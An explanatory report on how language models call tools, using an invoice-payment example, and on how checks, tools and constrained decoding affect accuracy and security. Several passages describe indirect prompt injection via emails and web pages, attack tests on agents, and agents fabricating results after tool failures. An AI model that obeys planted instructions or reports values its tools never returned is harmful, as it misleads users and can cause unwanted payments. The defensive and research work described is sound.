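# Tools and validation layers around language models: reliability gains and security risks

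## How a language model uses tools, and where checks are placed

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Software then picks one of the likely candidates, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Because the model produces only text, it cannot open a web page or send an email on its own. Its stored knowledge of the world dates from its training, and it does arithmetic the same way it writes prose, by predicting one token at a time.

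Developers surround models with other programs. Some are tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter, which run when the model outputs a request for them. Others are validators, checks that a piece of output must pass before anything uses it. A validator may be a few lines of ordinary code or a second model. Tools and validators correct some of the model's mistakes. Tools also connect the model to text written by strangers and to systems where a mistake can cost money, so work on both reliability and security deals with these programs.

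A harness is the ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and applies the checks. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it make many tool calls in a row towards a goal. People use the term "agent" loosely, though. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

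### One invoice from request to payment

For example, a small company might use an assistant to handle its bills. An employee types, "Prepare the payment for the invoice that Harbour Paper emailed this morning." The developer has connected the assistant to four tools: `read_email`, `calculate`, `find_supplier` and `prepare_payment`. The payment tool only creates a draft in the company's banking software, and a person must approve the draft before any money moves.

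The harness begins by assembling a request to the model from the developer's standing instructions, the employee's sentence and a description of each tool. Each description has a name, a plain-language explanation and a schema, which is a formal description of the fields and types that a piece of structured text must have. The schema for `prepare_payment` might require a supplier number, an invoice number, a numeric amount, a currency from a short list and an account, and allow no other fields. Everything the model reads before it writes a reply is called its context, which includes the tool descriptions. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's servers insert the descriptions into the opening instructions as text, in a syntax that OpenAI trained its models on. Tool descriptions take up space in the context and cost money like any other text, and OpenAI suggests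 offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn.

The model then writes a reply. Training has made the reply likely to contain a tool call when a tool would help, which is structured text that gives the tool's name and arguments. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The harness extracts the name and arguments, checks them, runs the corresponding program and adds the result to the context. It then sends the full context back to the model, because the model retains nothing between requests. In Anthropic's interface, each reply comes with a stop reason. The harness repeats these steps as long as that reason is a tool call. Any other reason, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal, ends the loop.

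For the invoice, the model calls `read_email` first and gets back the text of the message: 12 boxes of paper at €18.50, 3 toner cartridges at €64.00 and €15.00 for delivery. It sends the sum to `calculate`, which returns 429.00, and the company name to `find_supplier`, which returns a supplier number and the bank account on file. These two calls do not depend on each other, so the model may put both into one reply, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that any reply can hold several calls. Then comes the call that matters most:

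```json
{
  "tool": "prepare_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier_id": "S-1042",
    "invoice": "HP-2207",
    "amount": 429.00,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "account": "ACCT-3310"
  }
}
```

The harness runs it, and the banking software returns a tool result:

```json
{
  "status": "draft_created",
  "draft_id": "D-88",
  "approval": "waiting for finance"
}
```

With this result in its context, the model tells the employee that a draft for €429.00 awaits approval. This reply contains no tool call, so the loop stops. The employee's one request has led to four calls.

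### Who wrote what the model reads

When the model writes the payment call, its context holds text from at least five sources. The developer wrote the standing instructions, the employee wrote one sentence, and the model wrote the earlier calls. The tool makers wrote the tool descriptions, and some of them may work outside the developer's company. For example, the supplier lookup might come from an outside vendor through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data that other parties run. The email came from someone at Harbour Paper or someone posing as Harbour Paper, since anyone with the address can email that inbox.

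The user's words can be a tiny share of what the model receives. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, which write and edit software, and captured the first request that each release sent to its model. In one capture from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the request. This share was extremely low because the test sentence had only five words, but a sentence a hundred times as long would still have made up only about 3%, and a first request does not yet contain tool results. In the latest releases of three of the five agents, tool definitions dominated the request.

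To the model, all of it arrives as a single sequence of tokens. Labels inside the sequence, which engineers call roles, mark whom a passage speaks for: the system or developer, the user, or the model itself in its earlier replies. The labels are conventions, and companies differ over them. Anthropic's interface takes a tool result back inside a message with the user's role, while OpenAI's sample code for one of its interfaces gives tool results a role of their own. So a label is a poor guide to who wrote something. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a set of attack tests on a working agent, sort the context by origin. Their context at step *t* is

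Cₜ = (C_sys-dev, C_user, C_agent,ₜ, C_env,ₜ)

that is, the rules from the system and developer, the user's request, the agent's own history, and whatever has come in from the environment, such as emails, web pages and tool outputs. They trust the developer's and the user's parts. Everything from the environment counts as untrusted, even where the software files it under a role that normally carries instructions.

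The model has to infer that difference from labels and wording. An indirect prompt injection succeeds when the model fails to do this and follows an instruction that a stranger planted in an email or a web page. Third-party tool descriptions don't fit neatly into the four-part division because they appear with the developer's material, though the developer may never have read them closely.

### Four places for a check

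A harness can apply checks at four points of the cycle.

| Place | What the check examines | On the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The call as the model writes it | Each candidate token, against the schema | Letters cannot appear where the amount belongs |
| The finished output | A complete call or a complete answer | The amount equals the calculator's total |
| Incoming results | What a tool returned, before the model reads it | The email contains a passage that gives the assistant orders |
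| Outgoing actions | What the call would do if it ran | The account matches the supplier register, and a person approves the draft |

OpenAI's tool descriptions include a "strict" flag that enforces the schema. The usual way to check a call as the model writes it is constrained decoding, in which software rules out, at each step, the tokens that would break the schema. This ensures that the call has the right form, but its values can still be wrong. For example, a schema that requires a number would accept 4290.00 even if the correct amount were 429.00.

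Checks on the finished output can catch some of the remaining errors. The simplest only test whether the harness can process the call. For instance, OpenAI's sample code raises an error when a reply names a tool that does not exist. Others recompute a total, run a test on generated code or have a second model judge the answer. These latter checks apply equally to a final answer that calls no tool.

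These checks differ from checks on outgoing actions, although both may examine the same few lines of structured text and often sit side by side in the code. An action check decides whether a call should run, since a call can have the right fields and the right sum and still be a payment that nobody in the company wanted. Zhao and colleagues write the action check as a gate. The harness turns the context Cₜ into an input xₜ, the model Π returns uₜ = Π(xₜ), and if uₜ is a tool call, the gate P(Cₜ, uₜ) returns one of three decisions: allow, review or block. "Allow" runs the tool and adds its result to the next context, "review" pauses for a human, and "block" denies the call. The gate needs the context as well as the call because whether €429.00 to account ACCT-3310 is a proper payment depends on who asked for it and on whether the account number came from the supplier register or from the email.

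Some protections at this point work without judging the call. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks executed code can reach, so a bad program does less damage, whether the harm is deliberate or accidental. Developers can also leave the model fewer arguments to fill in, and OpenAI advises against asking it for any that the application already knows. Under that advice, `prepare_payment` would have no account field, and the harness would take the account from the register. The model could then no longer copy a wrong account number from an email, but it could still pick the wrong supplier.

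Incoming tool results can be difficult to check because the developer's harness does not always receive them before the model does. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. Usually, the search runs and the model receives the results on those servers, and the customer's application then receives the reply with a record of what ran. Customers cannot screen a web page before the model reads it in that arrangement, so they have to rely on Anthropic's screening or run their own search tool.

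### From WebGPT to MCP

The cycle took shape over about three years. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to answer questions by issuing text commands to a web browser and collecting quotations as references. In May 2022 the Israeli company AI21 Labs described MRKL, which used a language model to route queries to specialised modules such as a calculator or a database. In October 2022 researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a way of prompting a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions. The result of each action was added to the text before the next step, and most agents still use some form of that loop. Toolformer, which Meta published in February 2023, needed only a handful of examples per tool. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept the calls whose results made the following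 words easier to predict, then trained the model on the text with those calls included. Commercial interfaces followed in June 2023, when OpenAI introduced function calling. Developers described their functions in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and models trained for the purpose replied with matching calls. Developers still had to build a separate connection for each combination of tool and application, and MCP was meant to standardise those connections. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, trace it to the summer of 2024, when Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024, and in December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

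### Tool use in 2026

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct figures on everyday tool use, drawn from OpenAI's own logs. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, included at least one call to an external tool, compared with 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT. Weekly Codex users had increased more than fivefold since January, but fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, compared with 17.3% of those with organisational accounts. Most people who use tools through a model probably do so in an ordinary chat window, perhaps without noticing.

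Use seems to have grown steeply since then, though the figures are less reliable. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that by August, MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level. The foundation gives no absolute count, and OpenAI was widening ChatGPT's support for MCP that summer, so the increase may reflect a small starting point more than a change in habits. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million a month a year earlier, but an unknown share of such downloads comes from automated build systems. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said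 they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year before. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

The mix of tools has also changed. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into those that read data, those that help with analysis and those that act on something outside the model. In the invoice example, these would be `read_email`, `calculate` and `prepare_payment`. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the acting tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65%. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether anyone then called the tools. Most of the acting tools served medium-stakes work such as editing files, but higher-stakes use for financial transactions was growing fast. Software work dominates throughout. In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (Baumann et al., 2026), more than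 45% of tool calls were shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can do nearly anything the user's account can.

For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. These figures are based on Claude's reading of single calls. Anthropic could not see safeguards that customers had built elsewhere, so the true coverage may be higher. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

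## What search, calculators and code execution add to accuracy

In the invoice example, a current model would almost always get the total of €429.00 without calling `calculate`, but predicting digits token by token does not guarantee a correct sum. A calculator follows fixed rules and returns the exact total however long the numbers are. A code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, does the same for anything a short program can work out, such as counting items or finding the date 30 days ago.

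A search engine supplies facts that are missing from a model's memory. Without them, models often guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a test of this in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Models answer from memory and may decline. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the current version has 3,000, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The highest accuracy on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 79%, by Claude Fable 5.2. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest such share, at 4%.

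With a search tool, the model can read a page published last week and link to it. But it still needs some knowledge to write a useful query. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a model asked about MCP that does not recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

### The same problem in prose and in code

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, short for program-aided language models, had a model write a program for each problem and left the working-out to a Python interpreter. They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in steps before the answer. One of their problems concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left? In prose, the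 model added 93 and 39 to get 132, subtracted 132 and then 6 from 200, and answered 62. A program in PAL's style looks like this:

```python
loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

Python returns the correct answer, 74, but the arithmetic in the prose version is also right. The model's mistake was to subtract the returned loaves instead of adding them, and Python would have returned 62 for a program with the same mistake. The interpreter does the calculation, but the model still has to understand the problem. Writing the plan as code with meaningful names seems to help with that. When Gao and colleagues replaced the names in their example programs with single letters, the share of problems solved fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, although the names don't affect how Python runs a program.

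"PAL: Program-aided Language Models" tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Codex solved 65.6% with chain of thought and 72.0% with PAL, in which the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it. The gain is modest because the arithmetic is easy, and about half of the numbers in GSM8K are integers from 0 to 8. The paper also introduced a harder version, GSM-Hard, which replaces one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy on GSM-Hard fell to 23.1% with chain of thought but only to 61.2% with PAL. In 16 of 25 cases inspected, the model's written steps were nearly the same for the small and the large numbers, which suggests that the errors came mainly from the arithmetic.

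To check whether the code format alone explained the gain, "PAL: Program-aided Language Models" also asked the model to write the program and then predict its output without an interpreter. The model solved 23.2% of GSM8K that way. But PAL needs a model that can program. With text-davinci-001, an older and weaker model, chain of thought beat PAL.

### The steps between a call and a right answer

A tool improves an answer only if several steps succeed in a row. Suppose the model calls the tool on a share *c* of questions. The call is right with probability *q*, which malformed calls and wrong choices of tool reduce. A right call brings back a right result with probability *t*, and the model uses a right result correctly with probability *r*. Where it makes no call, it answers correctly with probability *a*. If every failed call counts as an error, then

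accuracy ≈ *cqtr* + (1 − *c*)*a*

With the invented values *c* = 0.9, *q* = 0.95, *t* = 0.98, *r* = 0.97 and *a* = 0.6, accuracy is 0.81 + 0.06 = 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the model alone. Each step after the call fails at most 5% of the time, but together these failures spoil almost 10% of calls.

Tool calls raise accuracy only when *qtr* is greater than *a*. A model that gets 95% of questions right unaided would fall to about 91% with the same tool, so better models have less to gain from a tool and can lose accuracy by using it. The formula is crude because it ignores that a model may notice an error message and try again, and may call the tool more often on questions it finds hard.

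Toolformer gives an early measurement of several of these quantities. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, started from GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. Their training text kept a call only if

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

where *L*⁺ is the model's error in predicting the next words when it has seen the call and its result, *L*⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and *τ* is a threshold.

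The team then tested the trained model with tool calls switched off and on. On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, it scored 14.8% without tools and 40.4% with them. GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0% without tools. Search helped much less, raising the score on TriviaQA's trivia questions from 46.7% to 48.8%, while GPT-3 reached 65.9% without tools. Schick and colleagues attributed this to a simple search engine that often returned poor matches, and to the model's limit of one call per question, which kept it from trying a better query.

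They also varied *c* directly by making the model more likely to call a tool. On T-REx, a test in which the model completes statements with a missing fact, it called a tool on 40.3% of items under ordinary generation and scored 47.8%. Raising the call rate to 98.1% increased the score to 53.5%. Under ordinary generation, the model got 44.3% right on the items where it made no call, compared with 34.9% across all items when it had no tools, so it had mostly skipped calls on the easier items.

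### With and without tools in 2026

Anthropic tested several recent models in both conditions for its Claude Fable 5.1 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The results in the mathematics row are for the closely related Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Test | Task | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions in dozens of subjects | 60.9% | 65.0% |
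| ArXivMath | Research-level mathematics problems | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| Chartography | Reading values from specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Writing code that rebuilds a 3D part from pictures (overlap with the original, from 0 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | Professional questions about long documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

For Humanity's Last Exam, the tools were web search, a page fetcher and code execution. Because the questions are public, a model searching the web might find a page that discusses the answers, which would inflate only the score with tools. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the test, had another model, Claude Opus 5, check all transcripts for answers taken from such sources, and marked the confirmed cases as wrong. A blocklist can only cover known pages, so a few leaked answers may have got through.

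The remaining gain is 4.1 points. The exam's designers wanted questions that a quick search would not answer, so this figure probably understates how much search helps with everyday questions. The gain was larger for two earlier models that scored lower without tools, at 6.0 points for Claude Fable 5 and 7.0 for Claude Opus 5. This fits the formula, but three models are weak evidence of a trend.

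The mathematics result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference is 5 of 196 attempts (four at each of 49 problems).

A cropping tool and a sandbox for running code on the image file doubled the model's score on Chartography. The model could use them to enlarge a region and measure it. On GDP.pdf, the same kind of tools did not improve Fable 5.1's score, but Fable 5's rose from 82.7% to 87.1%.

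Search gives the largest gains on facts that change. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them small, on FreshQA, a question set that includes such facts, and on arithmetic problems with answers to three decimal places. Average accuracy on the factual questions was about 53% from memory and 94.2% with search results that contained the right answer. On arithmetic, it rose from about 86% to 99.8% with a code interpreter. These are best cases, because the tools returned correct information.

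### Calling too seldom and too often

A model that can choose when to call often chooses badly. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs. Each model answered once without search, once with compulsory search and once with a free choice. The difference between a question's scores with and without search is what they call the tool's utility for that question:

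Δ\*(*x*) = *s*ᴬᵀ(*x*) − *s*ᴺᵀ(*x*)

Here *s*ᴬᵀ is the score when the model always uses the tool, and *s*ᴺᵀ is the score when it has no tool. Ignoring cost, the best policy is to call the tool whenever Δ\* is positive.

When models could choose whether to search, Mistral Small 3.1 never did and scored 0.70, although compulsory search would have given it 0.83. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters searched every time. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of questions and scored 0.85, the same as without search and slightly below its 0.86 with compulsory search. A policy that always picked the higher-scoring option for each question would have reached 0.94. Part of that gain may be luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, and taking the better of two answers would raise the average score even if search made no difference.

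Wu and colleagues tested search with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Search improved its answers to 44% of the 350 questions it had answered poorly or only fairly from memory, but worsened its answers to 32% of the 150 it had answered well. Unnecessary searches can therefore make good answers worse, as well as adding delay and expense.

Exact tools can have this problem too. On GSM-Hard, the small Llama model called a calculator on 97% of problems and solved 2% of them. When the researchers limited calls to 20% of problems, it solved 14%. The calculator was deterministic, so the losses came from what the model sent to it or did with the results.

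*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also compared when models called a calculator or a search tool with when they actually needed it. It found that the same models could call tools too often in one setting and too rarely in another, so a general instruction to call more or less often is a poor remedy. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested a prompt that told models to use tools sparingly. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy on hard tasks and gained slightly on the others, so the effect depends on the model.

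In another approach, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the model could answer alone. When they used the classifier to control tool calls, Mistral's score rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on the descriptions but fell from 0.51 to 0.43 on GSM-Hard. They found it much harder to predict whether a call would help than whether the model needed one.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes an extreme case of needless tool calls in a small Tamil-first model. One training version called a tool on 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none, and once searched Wikipedia for "hi". The developers found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated messages that needed a tool from those that did not. Subtracting this direction cut the needless calls to 126 and kept all 19 needed ones. They did not deploy the fix because hand-written rules already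 prevented most needless calls, and adding the fix produced only two more usable replies out of 159.

### When the tool is wrong

Even without an attacker, a tool can return a wrong answer because a web page is out of date or a program has a bug. Yang and colleagues measured how 14 models respond to such errors by giving them real tool results with only the part that mattered for the answer altered. In the main search condition, they replaced the correct value with a plausible one that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with it, such as a former chancellor in place of the current one. For the code interpreter, they changed the size of the printed number by 1% to 100% and, in half of the problems, also reversed its sign. They also tested document summaries written by a second model.

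The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content appeared in a tool result and then in the final answer. It averaged 68.0% for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for code. Some of this adoption is reasonable, because a model that lacks current information about who holds an office should rely on a search engine over what it learned in training.

The override rate measures how often a model accepted wrong tool output on questions it had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. It was 56.4% for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for code. GPT-5.4-nano got 93.6% of the arithmetic right on its own, yet it accepted the wrong output on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. In a smaller search test with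 GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the override rates were between 33% and 40%.

The search test is probably harsher than the open web, where a second query often turns up a page that disagrees, because the researchers wrote one fixed false answer into the results for each question. But in the code test the models could do the arithmetic themselves, and their reasoning shows that many noticed the problem. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they adopted a wrong number from the interpreter, and in most of those runs they also mentioned the correct value. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content came with a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave at least half of those warnings, and the rate for the other 13 models was 1.5%.

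Six models adopted wrong calculations 40.2% of the time when the results came from their own tool calls, but 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups differed in other ways, such as access to tools, so the output's labelled source may not fully explain the gap. Still, pasting a false number into the prompt as a test would greatly underestimate how often models adopt wrong results from their own tools.

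Errors add up when one tool feeds another. On tasks that required models to look up a fact and then calculate with it, accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned correct results and between 20% and 26% when both returned wrong ones. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared an agent using a bad tool with the same agent receiving no tool feedback, and found that the agent did worse when the tool's results were persistently misleading. In the formula, *t* is then so low that *qtr* is below *a*.

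It is unclear whether stronger models will solve this. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer wrong results, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found the reverse with a graph neural network, a program that learns to classify items from the links between them. Agents accepted its output wholesale, and stronger models did so more completely. The results may differ because a capable model can check a sum or a well-known fact itself but has no easy way to check a classifier's label.

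Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls helps a little. When Yang and colleagues gave six models this instruction, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, and accuracy did not fall when the tools were right. Training did not do much better. The most effective training method they tried on search lowered adoption by 4.7 points in one model, but it also lowered that model's accuracy by 1.7 points when the search results were correct.

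### Ignoring a right result

A more sceptical model will also reject some correct results. Yang and colleagues also told models to compare each search result with prior knowledge. This reduced the adoption of false results to 67.6%, a larger reduction than the instruction to verify produced, but it lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even without any such instruction, the models answered 5.8% of questions wrongly when search had returned correct information.

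*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a study of models that work with images, lists four kinds of wasted tool call: those that repeat earlier calls, miss the goal, use the wrong tool, or return evidence the model doesn't use. It counted 69.0% of the calls made by an existing model, SenseNova-MARS-8B, as both necessary and used. The study's own model, trained with rewards for useful calls, reached 78.8%.

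Tools sometimes return no usable result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines agents that state values their tools never returned. It separates failures that the tool signals, such as a timeout or an error code, from those in which the tool reports success but returns an empty, cut-off or corrupted result. This distinction accounted for almost all of the variation in the agents' behaviour. In both cases, the agent should tell the user that the lookup failed.

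### What a citation guarantees

Search lets a model cite its sources, so a reader can check a claim without trusting the model. The citation is only useful if the page supports the claim, and readers who do not open the link will not notice when it doesn't. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that the model gathers and condenses the material, so it may misrepresent a source it cites.

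The European Broadcasting Union tested AI assistants across languages and regions and found that they misrepresented news content in 45% of cases, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. The figure is for whole answers, so the error rate for single citations may be quite different.

A claim can also be false even when its citation is accurate, because the cited page is wrong. For example, an answer that wrongly names Albert II as the first animal in orbit could link to a page that says so. A careful reader would consider who published the page, but models seem to do this very little. Yang and colleagues attached source names to their false search results and told six models to take the source into account. The models adopted the false answer 72.2% of the time when the label was Reuters and 71.1% when it was X, the social network.

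## Making the model write a valid tool call

A tool can run only if the harness can read the call. If the model leaves out a brace, or writes "€429" where the schema requires a number, the payment draft fails whether or not €429 was the right amount. Constrained decoding prevents nearly all of these format errors, but it doesn't prevent wrong values.

### From a schema to forbidden tokens

Constrained decoding acts after the model has computed the probabilities for the next token and before the software picks one, so it leaves the model unchanged.

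The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generate exactly the texts the schema permits. For `prepare_payment`, one rule might define an amount as one or more digits, optionally followed by a decimal point and more digits. The software then builds an automaton from the grammar, a simple machine that moves from one state to another as it reads text. Its state records its position in the call, such as just after the colon of the amount field. In each state, only some tokens can still lead to a complete valid call.

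Let *p*(*v*) be the model's probability for token *v*. The mask *m*(*v*) is 1 if the automaton can accept *v* in its current state and 0 if it cannot. The software then picks from the distribution

*p*′(*v*) = *m*(*v*)*p*(*v*) / Σᵤ *m*(*u*)*p*(*u*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *u*. The numerator sets every forbidden token to zero, and the denominator rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

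Suppose that after the colon in the amount field, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to `429`, 0.25 to a quotation mark, 0.10 to a euro sign and 0.05 to `64`. The quotation mark would start a text value and the euro sign is not part of a number, so the software sets both probabilities to zero. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.65, gives `429` a probability of 0.92 and `64` 0.08. The software picks one, the automaton moves to its next state, and the process repeats with a new mask.

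The hard part is working out quickly which tokens the grammar allows next. A model's vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens, and they don't line up with the pieces of the grammar. One token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field, while another contains half a field name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common shortcut, in which the software works out the allowed tokens for every state in advance and looks them up during generation.

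Outlines, an open-source library, uses a finite-state machine to determine which tokens the model may write next, according to vLLM, a project that makes software for running models on servers. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and no other memory, so it cannot match brackets nested to an arbitrary depth. XGrammar uses a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack that records which brackets are still open. llguidance, the engine behind the Guidance library, computes the allowed tokens during generation, so it needs almost no preparation.

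Constrained decoding tools differ in how long they take to prepare a schema. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured 4 to 8 milliseconds for XGrammar. Outlines averaged 2.0 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the model, and took 19.5 seconds in the worst case. Constraints can also speed up generation. Where the grammar allows only one possible text, such as the name of a required field, the software can insert it without running the model. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, measured 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance on function-calling schemas, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints.

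### What strict modes guarantee

Companies that sell access to models offer constrained decoding as a setting, often called strict mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (August 2024) reports results from the company's own test of complicated schemas. A GPT-4 model from 2023 produced matching output less than 40% of the time. A new GPT-4o model, which OpenAI had trained to follow schemas, reached 93% without constraints and 100% with them. Training therefore accounted for most of the improvement, but constraints removed the remaining 7% of failures, which would be too many for a program that makes thousands of calls a day.

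The 100% came with exceptions. If the model refused a request, the refusal arrived in a separate field instead of the promised structure. (Published work has found that output constraints can also weaken a model's refusals.) If the reply hit its length limit, the structure was incomplete, so a harness still has to check why generation stopped before it reads the call. The guarantee did not cover several calls in one reply, so OpenAI told developers who needed it to switch parallel calls off. It also covered only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas, and did not ensure that the values were right.

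A system's coverage of JSON Schema matters more than it may seem. Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 schemas from real software and tested six systems on most of them. The table shows the share of schemas for which each system produced compliant output.

| System | Function-calling schemas | Large schemas from GitHub (100 to 500 fields) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B without constraints | 90% | 13% |
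| Guidance | 96% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | under 1% |

The four open-source systems ran on the same small Llama model, but OpenAI and Gemini used their own models, so their rows are not directly comparable with the others. Both companies scored low mainly because they rejected schemas they did not fully support. Whenever OpenAI accepted one of the large schemas, the output complied. Outlines failed largely because it ran out of time; it had 40 seconds to prepare the schema and another 40 to generate the output. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, where Guidance began. All these systems have changed since early 2025. The first column is more relevant to ordinary tool calls, and there the constraints added only 3 to 6 points.

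When an engine rejects a schema, the failure is visible, but an engine can also accept a schema and apply it wrongly. If it allows a token that the schema forbids, the output may be invalid, and a later check can catch that. If it blocks a token that the schema allows, the output still passes every check on its form, but the model may have had to write something other than the right answer.

In *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, Picard compared the masks of three engines at 431,966 positions in 5,047 schemas to find tokens they wrongly allowed or wrongly forbade. When the engines disagreed about a token, Picard had an engine that allowed it complete the output, then checked the result. For example, an engine that allows a slash after "2026" in a date field is wrong, because the date format requires hyphens. XGrammar wrongly allowed about 3.4 million tokens and wrongly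 forbade about 91,000. llguidance wrongly allowed 429 and wrongly forbade about 1.5 million. dotjson had no errors of either kind.

dotjson belongs to .txt, the company that ran the test and also makes Outlines. Before counting, Picard set aside millions of disagreements per engine as deliberate departures from the standard, including 3.4 million for dotjson. Some of these are clearly sensible, such as refusing email addresses with comments inside them, which the standard permits. Still, the zero depends partly on the company's own view of what counts as a bug.

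### Masking changes which valid answer is likely

Even a perfect mask has a side effect. Suppose a model begins its output with token A with probability 0.9 and with token B with probability 0.1. Its continuation is valid 10% of the time after A and always valid after B. Without a mask, the model writes a valid output beginning with A in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of cases and one beginning with B in 0.1 × 1 = 10%. If a developer discarded the invalid outputs, 9/19 of the rest, or 47%, would begin with A.

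With masking, the model picks A 90% of the time, because both tokens are allowed at the first step and the mask changes nothing there. After A, the mask forces a continuation that the model gave a low probability, and the choice of A can't be undone.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a general formula for this. They call the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t* the feasible mass, *α*ₜ. If the unconstrained model would write a valid output *z* with probability *p*(*z*), then masking produces it with probability

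*q*(*z*) = *p*(*z*) / (*α*₁ × *α*₂ × … × *α*ₜ)

If only the second token determines whether the A output is valid, masking gives A a probability of 0.09 / (1 × 0.1) = 0.9 and B a probability of 0.10 / (1 × 1) = 0.1. Masking therefore favours outputs that include steps where the model assigned high probability to invalid tokens. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes this effect as amplifying low-probability outputs.

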